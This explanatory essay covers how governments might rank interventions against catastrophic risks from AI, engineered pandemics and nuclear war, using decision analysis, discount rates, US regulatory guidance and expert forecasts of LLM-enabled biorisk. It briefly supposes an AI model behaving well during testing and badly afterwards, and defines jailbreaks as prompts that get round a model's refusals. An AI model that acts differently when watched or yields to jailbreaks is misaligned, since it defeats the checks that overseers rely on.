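# How to prioritise interventions against catastrophic technological risks

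## What prioritising interventions involves

Prioritising interventions against catastrophic technological risks means deciding which measures to fund, how much to spend on each, and which to start first. An intervention here is anything someone could fund, enact or carry out to reduce a risk. The methods for choosing among them come mostly from decision analysis, which took shape at Harvard and Stanford in the 1960s, and from later work on decisions where people cannot agree on the probabilities.

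Suppose a ministry has $100 million to spend over five years on two dangers: a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, and a disaster from advanced AI that people misuse or lose control of. Officials have five proposals. To reduce the pandemic risk, the ministry could pay for checks on orders of synthetic DNA so that customers cannot simply buy the parts of a dangerous virus, sequence waste water to catch new pathogens early, or stockpile respirators. To reduce the AI risk, it could set up a unit to test models before release, or fund research on keeping AI agents under human control. Together, the proposals would cost about $300 million, so the officials have to drop or shrink some of them and decide what to start this year.

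A catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology, through accident, misuse or loss of control, causes harm on the scale of a global catastrophe. Where that scale begins is a matter of convention. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, sets the threshold at the collapse of modern global civilisation. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, mention another definition that requires the death of a quarter of humanity, and they regard such numerical thresholds as arbitrary. Their classification distinguishes disasters from technologies such as AI and biotechnology by the large effects that a small number of actions can have across the world. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that has done much of the work in this area.

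### Rankings of risks, rankings of interventions, and plans

Officials who ask for advice on such a decision may get any of three products, which are easy to confuse.

A ranking of risks orders dangers by size, which usually means probability multiplied by severity, the definition in GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis*. Experts produce such a ranking when they score AI risks by likelihood and harm. A ranking of interventions orders measures by what each would achieve, often per dollar. To make one, analysts must estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, which a ranking of risks doesn't include. A plan sets out which measures to carry out, in what order, and under what conditions to change course. For example, the ministry might fund the DNA checks from January, open the AI testing unit with ten staff, and double the staff if the testers find a model that can help a novice build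 a weapon.

Baum and Barrett point out that larger risks do not necessarily offer better opportunities for risk reduction, because the available actions may barely reduce the risk or may cost too much. People often mistake a ranking of risks for a ranking of interventions, and conclude that the biggest danger should get most of the money.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. The ministry's advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at 5 per cent, and the chance of an engineered pandemic of similar severity at 1 per cent. The testing unit would cost $100 million and lower the AI risk from 5 to 4.9 per cent. The DNA checks would cost $50 million and lower the pandemic risk from 1 to 0.8 per cent. The AI risk is five times larger, but a dollar spent on DNA checks reduces risk four times as much as a dollar spent on the testing unit.

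### Baseline, expected value and cost-effectiveness

The 5 per cent and the 1 per cent are baselines, the levels of risk that the ministry expects without the intervention. A baseline may differ from today's risk because other people will act in the meantime. If DNA companies are going to introduce the checks anyway, the ministry's money only makes the checks earlier or stricter, and the true effect is smaller than 0.2 percentage points.

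Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a pandemic would kill a billion people, then lowering its probability by 0.2 percentage points saves two million lives in expectation. Nobody will observe those two million saved lives, because the pandemic will either happen or not.

Cost-effectiveness is the risk reduction, or some other stated benefit, per unit of money or another scarce resource. Baum and Barrett write it, in slightly different notation, as

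cost-effectiveness of *a* = *X* × (*P*₀ − *P*ₐ) / *C*ₐ

where *P*₀ is the baseline probability of global catastrophe, *P*ₐ the probability with intervention *a*, *C*ₐ the cost of *a*, and *X* the severity of the catastrophe. They chose this form because *X* may be astronomically large, or on some views infinite, and an expected value with such a number in it is hard to work with. When the ministry compares two interventions, *X* stands on both sides and cancels, so no official has to put a price on the end of civilisation.

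The cancelling works only if the catastrophes are equally bad, a limitation that Baum and Barrett acknowledge. Suppose the AI catastrophe would mean human extinction and the pandemic a collapse from which civilisation recovers. If the ministry counts extinction as more than four times as bad as the collapse, the testing unit ranks above the DNA checks. It also ranks above them if it would cut the AI risk by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.1. It is hard to see what evidence would let an adviser distinguish between those two estimates.

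### Why these risks strain ordinary analysis

GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction* compares estimating the risk of a global catastrophe with estimating the risk of dying in a car crash. There are many car crashes to study, but nothing has ever destroyed modern global civilisation, so there are no past cases to count. The lack of past cases is also poor evidence of safety because, as Baum notes, if such a catastrophe had happened, there might be nobody alive to record it. This problem is known as the observation selection effect.

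Analysts fall back on near misses. To estimate the probability of nuclear war, Baum's group compiled 60 incidents that might have led to one, including a crisis over Iranian Azerbaijan in 1946 and the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Deriving a probability from these incidents is much harder. For the Hawaii alert to start a war, someone with the authority to launch nuclear weapons would have had to receive the warning and act on it within the 38 minutes before it was corrected, and Baum sees no sign that this came close to happening. The record of other incidents is ambiguous, and scholars disagree about them. Analysts can therefore use near misses to estimate how often events get partway to a catastrophe, but they have to rely on judgement to estimate how likely those events were to go the rest of the way.

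Analysts also dispute the models. Asteroid impact is perhaps the best understood global catastrophic risk, since the physics is Newtonian and there is a long record of collisions. Even so, Baum and Barrett describe a 2016 analysis that contradicted earlier studies, which had held that only asteroids at least a kilometre across could cause a "cataclysmic" collision, with an energy of 200 megatons or more. The 2016 analysis lowered the minimum to 300 metres and attributed most of the risk to asteroids smaller than a kilometre. How such a collision would affect human society remains unclear. For artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans, Baum and Barrett found no consensus in 2018 even on whether or when anyone would build it.

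When losses are irreversible, a bad estimate can't be corrected by trial and error. If a road-safety measure fails, the accident figures will show it, but a catastrophe without recovery allows no second attempt. The absence of a catastrophe also provides little evidence that a measure worked. If the ministry funds the DNA checks and ten years pass without disaster, its advisers would have thought that outcome about 94 per cent likely even with no spending (treating the two dangers as independent).

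The technology changes while a study is under way. An expert who estimates what pre-release testing achieves has particular models and tests in mind. If the study takes two years, the ministry will apply the estimate to other systems, possibly from other developers, and the old tests may no longer catch what they used to.

Together, these difficulties amount to deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines this as a condition where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities of key variables, or the value of alternative outcomes. The ministry's advisers could disagree about all three at once: whether testing a model before release prevents misuse afterwards, whether the risk is 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent, and how much worse extinction is than collapse.

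### The steps of the analysis

A decision analysis of the ministry's problem has seven steps.

1. State the decision and the objective: who decides, by when, with what budget, and what counts as success.
2. List the options, including doing nothing and waiting.
3. Estimate the baseline for each risk.
4. Estimate what each option would change, by asking experts or by modelling the path from the intervention to the harm.
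5. Choose a set that fits the budget, allowing for overlaps and dependencies between measures.
6. Test the set under other assumptions, and look for futures in which it fails.
7. Decide what starts now, what waits for more information, and which observations would change the plan.

The middle of this list corresponds to four questions that Baum and Barrett consider central to the subject: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. They then rephrase the questions in terms of systems of risk and suites of actions, because one action often affects several risks. Spare capacity in supply chains, for example, helps after many kinds of disaster. Other actions lower one risk but raise another. Restricting advanced AI might prevent a loss of control, but Baum observes that it might also deprive society of help against other catastrophes, an effect that an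 analyst who looked only at AI risk would miss.

Some decisions need only a few of the steps. GCRI gives the example of nuclear power, which reduces the risk from climate change but may increase the risk of nuclear war by spreading nuclear know-how and materials. Analysts would have to quantify both effects to compare them. But if energy conservation and renewables are clearly preferable, because they reduce the climate risk without adding to the risk of nuclear war, analysts can skip the calculation. GCRI advises starting with a small, simple analysis and continuing only if it looks likely to guide the decision. That seems right for AI as well, where a long study can go out of date before anyone uses it.

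### Two traditions

Decision analysts treat a probability as a measure of someone's belief, so they can ask for one even about an event that has never happened. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces the history of this idea. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms should choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the chooser values an outcome. They took the probabilities as given, as at a roulette table. In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and derived both utilities and probabilities, understood as degrees of belief, from a person's preferences.

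Ronald Howard of Stanford named "decision analysis" in 1966 and two years later set out a "decision analysis cycle" for working through a problem, while Howard Raiffa of Harvard published an influential introductory text. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe the field as mainly prescriptive, meaning that practitioners use the theory to help people decide better, while making approximations and watching for errors in human judgement. Savage made such an error himself when his preferences in a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais broke his own axioms, and he revised the preferences after thinking the problem through again.

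The ministry can still do the calculation without past cases by using its advisers' own probability estimates. But if one adviser puts the probability at 5 per cent, another at 0.05 per cent, and neither can persuade the other, the ranking may depend on which adviser the minister trusts.

The other tradition, deep-uncertainty decision support, developed in response to this problem. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that analysts ask which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. A later summary, *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006), describes using computers to help frame strategies that work well across a wide range of plausible futures. Robust Decision Making, one method in this family, has been tested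 mainly in water management and adaptation to climate change.

In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018) compares this applied work with decision theory as philosophers practise it. He begins from a table in which the rows are the available acts, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of one act in one state. Decision theorists have many rules for choosing an act when probabilities are missing or vague. One rule judges each act by its worst consequence, while others replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. All of these rules need a finished table, and the applied researchers put much of their effort into building it by working out which acts to include and how to divide the future into possible states.

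As one example, Helgeson describes a stylised study by Brown and colleagues of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The study began with the existing reservoirs and a target of a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. Brown and colleagues then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss the target. This sorts every possible climate into two categories, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". The usual procedure would be to forecast the region's climate in detail and then look for a policy to match, but here climate scientists have to judge only the chance of each category. One drawback is that "Too Dry" covers both a supply that is 90 per cent reliable and one that is 30 per cent reliable. Another is that the dividing line suits the existing reservoirs better than it suits any alternative.

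The ministry could treat its AI testing unit in the same way. Before anyone argues about the probability of catastrophe, officials could ask what would make the unit fail. For instance, developers might withhold their strongest models, or a model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. The advisers who disagree about the 5 per cent might well agree on that list.

Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in structuring the decision rather than in choosing an option. He infers this from where applied researchers spend their effort, which is suggestive but doesn't show that better structuring leads to better decisions. He notes that applied frameworks often have no discernible rule for picking the best option, so a ministry that used one would see its options more clearly but would still have to choose between them.

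After years of such work, GCRI concluded that it is far from clear which risks and interventions matter most. For advanced AI, the question is how far anyone can carry out each of the seven steps, and whether the results can support a ranking of interventions, a plan, or only a better list of options.

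## Choosing the objective and listing the options

Two officials can agree on every probability and still rank the same options differently if they have different objectives. Suppose option A would cut the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Option B costs the same and would cut the yearly chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive from 0.001 to 0.0005 per cent. A averts 50,000 expected deaths a year (0.5 per cent of 10 million) and B averts 40,000 (0.0005 per cent of 8 billion). An official who wants to avert as many deaths as possible should choose A, and one who wants to make human extinction less likely should choose B.

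### Deaths, extinction and future generations

Counting expected deaths lets a ministry compare a pandemic measure with a motorway barrier, and it requires no view about people who do not yet exist. The method assumes that each death is equally bad however many others die at the same time. Many people reject this assumption for extinction, which also prevents all later generations from existing. One reply is that the difference seldom matters in practice. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) treats catastrophe and extinction together because policies that guard against one will generally guard against the other.

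Measures against nuclear war look better if the objective is to reduce deaths than if it is to prevent a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that, over the next hundred years, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5 per cent, but the chance of one that destroys humanity's long-term potential is only 0.1 per cent.

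People who single out extinction do so mainly because nobody can recover from it. On this objective, the 50,000 lives that A saves count for nothing. Defenders of the objective can answer that a proper estimate would include indirect routes to extinction, since a disaster that kills 10 million people might start a war or leave civilisation weaker. If one such disaster in a thousand eventually led to extinction, A would reduce the chance of extinction by exactly as much as B. But nobody has data that would show whether the true figure is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million.

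A third objective adds up value across all generations. Under this objective, B ranks above A if the loss of later generations counts for more than 2 billion deaths, because 0.0005 per cent of 2 billion is 10,000, the number of deaths by which B falls short of A.

Whether A or B ranks first can depend on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the weight of later costs and benefits. Suppose that without extinction 130 million babies would be born every year for ever, roughly today's number, and that the ministry counts each birth prevented by extinction as one death. At a discount rate of *r*, the discounted total is 130 million divided by *r*. American agencies have for years used rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. At 3 per cent the total is 4.3 billion and B ranks first, while at 7 per cent it is 1.9 billion and A ranks first.

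Governments derive discount rates in different ways. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) contrasts the American practice of starting from market interest rates with the British approach. The UK government reaches 3.5 per cent by adding 1.5 per cent for people's preference for having things sooner to 2 per cent for economic growth, on the assumption that extra money is worth less to richer people. Growth is a reason to give less weight to a future person's money, but it is hard to see why it should make that person's life count for less.

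If analysts are unsure of the right discount rate, the effective rate is lower for more distant effects. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today at a rate of 1 per cent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is 18.5 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7 per cent. The same averaging over a single year gives 3.9 per cent. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, reports a consensus among economists for declining rates over several generations. Cordes accepts that the idea has support but warns that the exact schedule of rates is sensitive to its assumptions.

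The main worry about giving future generations full weight is that their interests will outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins imagines a policymaker who can fund either a programme that will very probably save a few thousand lives or one with a tiny and uncertain chance of preventing extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the second has the higher expected value at almost any probability above zero. He answers that officials should trust a claim less the larger the benefit it promises. On some models, the expected value then falls as the claimed benefit rises. He would also require a plausible case in words for any policy that depends on a very small probability of an enormous benefit. This requirement is sensible, though officials must still judge what is plausible.

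### What people would pay

Governments often avoid the question of future generations by asking what their own citizens would pay for safety. Economists estimate this from surveys or from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

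Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this method to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. They propose a package of vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Over ten years, the package would cost less than $400 billion and, they claim, cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

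An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe, if it happens, is at least 5 in 9, given a world population below 9 billion. So the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, and the rest is arithmetic:

- 0.055 per cent × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The last step is to discount the benefit at 7 per cent a year, as if it all came at the end of the decade. About 80 per cent of it, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose the low value of life and the high discount rate to make the test hard to pass. They consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic than 0.1.

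They give little support for their estimate of 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which only restates the estimate. Still, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the starting risk. If the starting risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is a much bolder claim.

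A package can also pass the test while some of its parts fail. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, nearly $300 billion goes on biological threats, and AI and nuclear war get up to $10 billion each. On the same assumptions, $10 billion of AI research needs to cut the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points to pay for itself. For the pandemic measures, they have a better argument, which needs no forecast of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

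Shulman and Thornley argue against asking governments to give future generations full weight, because such a policy would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive and no democracy would keep it up. A government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for it, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. They also expect the policy to achieve little more, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify the best measures and later ones add less. Suppose safer research would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. If each chance starts at 10 per cent, the overall risk is 1 per cent. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point. This example shows how returns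 can diminish, but not how fast they diminish across real programmes.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation leaves out refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they fail a test that counts only those lives, but they might prevent a permanent collapse. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion. Willingness to pay may depend on how researchers ask. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50 per cent did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

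Willingness to pay also depends on whose payments count. If the deaths in the opening example fell evenly across the world, A would save about 2,060 American lives a year in expectation and B about 1,650. If the event A prevents were entirely abroad, A would save no American lives. Under the 2003 US guidance, agencies should focus on US residents and report effects abroad separately, so in that case B would come first on the main figures.

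### Weights and ceilings

A ministry that cares about both deaths and extinction can give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores. Officials then have to state a trade-off that they would otherwise make silently. But with the usual scoring, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose each option's score on an objective is a fraction of the best result on the list, and deaths get a weight of 0.9 and extinction 0.1. A scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and B scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, so A ranks higher. Then someone adds option C, which averts 500,000 deaths, ten times as many as A, and does nothing about extinction. A's score falls to 0.09 and B's to about 0.17, so B now ranks above A.

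Officials can fix this by setting the weight in real units. They can ask the minister how many expected deaths it would be worth accepting to lower the yearly chance of extinction by 0.0005 percentage points. If the answer is more than 10,000, B ranks above A regardless of the other options on the list. Cordes, writing about weights for rich and poor, prefers to show each kind of effect separately and let politicians weigh them. That avoids hiding a value judgement in a total, but a minister with thirty options may still want a total.

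The ministry could instead set a ceiling on tolerable risk, meaning a maximum probability for a specified harm, and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Farber describes this as a "reliability constraint". Officials don't have to put a price on lives, and a regulator can impose a limit on a company without knowing the company's costs. A would meet a ceiling of 0.6 per cent a year for events that kill at least 10 million people, but B would not. The reverse is true of a ceiling of 0.0006 per cent for extinction. Under a ceiling, as under any rule that accepts whatever is good enough, reducing a risk further does not count in an option's favour.

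Phillips-Robins criticises precautionary rules that apply only above a threshold, and the criticism also applies to ceilings. Officials need probabilities to set the right threshold for each risk, and once they have those they might as well compare costs and benefits. This argument is persuasive for a ministry dividing its own budget, but less so for a regulator, who may want one public limit that every developer has to meet, even if it is somewhat too strict for some of them.

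### Catastrophe in US regulatory analysis

US agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB lets agencies present several scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain, and suggests further research. Farber complains that it gives no advice on how to construct or use the scenarios. An agency can then calculate the cost of a rule but describe the catastrophic risk only in words. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value pandemic mitigation, the prevention of bioterrorism or the regulation of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

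Farber would give agencies more tools, including computer searches for policies that work reasonably well in many possible futures. He particularly likes a rule called α-maxmin, in which officials take a weighted average of the worst and best cases they consider plausible, with α as the weight on the worst. In his example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Ignoring risk aversion, which he would include, an α of 0.7 gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = $7.3 billion, so a precaution that costs $5 billion and removes the harm is worth buying. If α is 0.4, the figure falls to $4.6 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. The calculation is simple enough for a minister to see that the decision depends on how pessimistic to be.

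Phillips-Robins rejects the idea behind such rules, that some probabilities can't be quantified. A policymaker has to choose, even if only to do nothing, and the choice amounts to a bet. He thinks agencies should estimate the probabilities as well as they can. He gives two reasons for distrusting the precautionary principle, the rule that one should act against extreme threats even when their probability is unknown. First, a regulator who always avoided the worst case would have to reject a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, because of a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious danger. Second, research on new pathogens might prevent a pandemic or cause one, so regulators can't use the principle to decide whether to allow it.

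Phillips-Robins does not completely trust the numbers either. In fat-tailed distributions, extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, whereas the expected maximum under a bell curve with the same mean and spread is about 16 per cent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with fat enough tails, and standard assumptions about risk aversion, the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly everything to avoid it. An analyst can prevent this by capping the loss, but the answer then depends on the cap. Phillips-Robins therefore asks for both a quantified analysis and a written argument.

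The two disagree less than it seems. A person's choice reveals only a bound on the probability they assign to a harm. A minister who declines a precaution that costs $5 billion and would remove a $1 trillion harm has implied, if money is the only concern, that the probability is below 0.5 per cent, which could mean 0.4 per cent or one in a billion. Farber's officials also have to judge probability when they decide which worst case is plausible enough to consider. Showing how the options rank at several probabilities, and the probability at which the ranking changes, would address most of both men's concerns.

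They also propose different changes to government procedure. Farber would adapt the language that agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, since officials and courts know it. Phillips-Robins proposes an amendment to Circular A-4 and a set of principles for decisions that involve no regulation. He also proposes an executive order requiring each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field and what to do about them.

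In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 guidance with a new *Circular No. A-4* (2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version had a default discount rate of 2 per cent and recommended a global point of view. Bergeson and Hutton report that OMB estimated the rate in almost the same way as in 2003, but with up-to-date numbers. In January 2025, a White House executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one, and Cordes confirmed in February 2026 that the 2003 version was still the guiding document. The passage that Farber criticised is therefore in force again. According to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, uses the 7 per cent rate in its accounts of regulatory costs and savings under the January 2025 order.

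Agencies may also be moving away from putting money values on uncertain benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency decided in January 2026 to stop pricing the health benefits of some pollution controls, on the grounds that the figures conveyed too much certainty. The agency will still quantify the reductions in emissions, but there is no such physical quantity to use instead for a catastrophe that has never happened.

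### Listing the options

An analyst can rank only the options on the list, and each option must specify who acts. "Check orders of synthetic DNA" is incomplete because the ministry could pay companies to run the checks or parliament could require them by law, and these options would differ in cost, coverage and starting date. Whether a measure is worth funding can also depend on who acts. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not fund it alone, but a group of nations that shared the cost should.

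Options should be compared by how much they reduce risk per unit of whatever is scarce, which may not be money. Suppose the ministry's research programme on controlling AI agents would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points using $50 million and 40 specialists, while the testing unit would achieve the same cut with $100 million and 20 specialists. The research reduces risk twice as much per dollar but half as much per specialist. If the country has only 40 such specialists, the comparison per specialist matters more. Time and political support can also be scarce. For example, a government that can pass only one technology bill this year has to compare how much each possible bill would reduce risk.

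Some options require others. A testing unit achieves little if developers can refuse to hand over their models, so the list should combine the unit and a legal right of access into one option, with a single estimate for both. Other options exclude each other, such as funding research on dangerous pathogens and banning it. If an analyst scores them separately, both may end up near the top.

Doing nothing also belongs on the list. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) asks agencies to assess the available alternatives to a regulation, including not regulating. But comparing a proposal only with doing nothing can make it look better or worse than it is. In the ministry's original figures, the testing unit cost $100 million for 0.1 percentage points, and DNA checks achieved four times as much per dollar. If a smaller unit tested only the few most capable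 models, cost $20 million and achieved 0.08 points, it would match the DNA checks per dollar, and the remaining $80 million of the full unit would buy just 0.02 points. An adviser who listed only the full unit would conclude that AI testing is poor value, when the problem is the size of the unit.

Such omissions are hard to notice because the results don't reveal them. Shulman and Thornley took most of their package from a presidential budget and published recommendations. The package includes research on AI safety and governance but no rule that binds AI developers, so their favourable result does not show whether research is a better use of effort than regulation. An analyst can make omissions less likely by asking people who disagree about the risk to add options before anyone estimates effects, and by including a smaller, a later and a compulsory version of each option.

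## Asking experts how much an intervention would help

For each option, the ministry needs to know the probability of catastrophe with and without the measure. There are no past cases to count, so its analysts have to ask experts for both probabilities. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. Without that structure, officials tend to ask whether DNA checks would help, hear that they would, and still not know whether the checks are worth $50 million.

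### The steps of an elicitation

Analysts first define the event so that anyone could later check whether it happened. If they ask about "a serious biological attack", one expert may imagine five deaths and another five million. A better question is whether humans will cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000 people. Even then, investigators might never agree on the epidemic's origin.

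The baseline depends on what other people will do anyway, so the analysts should either tell all the experts what to assume about this or have each expert write down their assumptions.

The analysts then ask for the same probability, assuming the intervention goes ahead. They have to define the intervention as precisely as the event, stating who must check which orders, in which countries and from what date. Differences between small probabilities are hard to judge, and few people could say whether a testing unit would lower a risk from 5 per cent to 4.9 or to 4.8. It is easier to estimate how many out of a hundred catastrophes the unit would prevent. An answer of two means the risk falls to 4.9 per cent, and an answer of four means it falls to 4.8.

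Once the experts have answered separately, the analysts show everyone the answers and reasons, without names, and let people revise. Researchers call this process the Delphi method when it is repeated over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to sway the others, and the exchange can clear up misunderstandings. An expert who thought that legally required checks on DNA orders would stop most attackers may reconsider after reading that a customer could order from a country that doesn't require them. But people may also move towards the average just because they can see it, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

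Last, the analysts combine the answers. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent, the ordinary average is 0.44 per cent, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) is 0.11 per cent. The choice of formula can change the answer almost fourfold. If the ministry wants an expected value and thinks each expert equally likely to be right, it should use the ordinary average. Many researchers report the median instead, because a single extreme answer can't shift it much.

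### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

A forecast conditional on an intervention reflects more than the intervention's effect, because the fact that a country adopted it is also evidence about that country. For example, an expert who hears that a country has passed a law on DNA orders might infer that parliament acted because of a recent narrow escape.

Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one alarming and one calm. Without a law, the yearly risk is 2 per cent in the alarming future and 0.2 per cent in the calm one. The law would halve the risk in either future, lowering the average from 1.1 to 0.55 per cent. Parliament has an 80 per cent chance of passing it if the future is alarming and a 10 per cent chance if it is calm. An expert who knows all this and calculates correctly will put the risk at 0.9 per cent if the law passes and at 0.53 per cent if it doesn't. A minister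 who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the law raises the risk by about 70 per cent.

To avoid this, analysts can ask experts what would happen if the ministry imposed the law for reasons unconnected with the danger, and tell them to assume the same history up to that date in both forecasts. Medical researchers separate a treatment from the reasons for giving it by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can assign laws at random to copies of the world, so analysts have to trust that the experts followed the instruction.

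The problem also affects forecasts about the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. A government that slowed AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by eight percentage points, because progress might also be slow if powerful AI is harder to build than people thought, and that world could be safer than one where it is easy to build but a government has held it back. The institute claims only that the scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

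### Forecasts of epidemics and of two safeguards

The institute had earlier run a survey about particular safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might affect the risk of an epidemic like the one defined above. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 59 per cent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had doctorates.

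Participants first estimated the yearly risk for 2028 outright. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what LLMs could do, and for some of these they also assumed that safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
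|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and both safeguards are in force | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for developers to keep the weights of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained system) private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The other is a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders, much like the ministry's DNA checks.

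Together, the safeguards lower the median from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, a cut of 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds. Since the epidemic kills more than 100,000 people by definition, the safeguards would save an expected 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 lives a year at least. If a typical epidemic of this kind would kill a million, they would save 8,500. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use, saving even 850 lives a year would be worth about $6 billion annually, if lives count equally in every country.

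The estimate of 850 lives saved applies only if LLMs already enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If the ministry thinks there is a one in five chance of that, this situation adds 170 lives to the expected number saved. The safeguards might also save lives if LLMs were less capable, so the ministry would need forecasts for other situations too.

The ministry also could not credit DNA screening with the whole 0.85-point reduction. If screening alone would lower the risk to 0.6 per cent and model safeguards alone would lower it to 0.7 per cent, then screening would remove 0.65 points when introduced first but only 0.3 points when the safeguards were already in force. An elicitation meant to guide spending on one measure has to include a forecast for that measure alone and another for the measure combined with whatever else is likely to happen.

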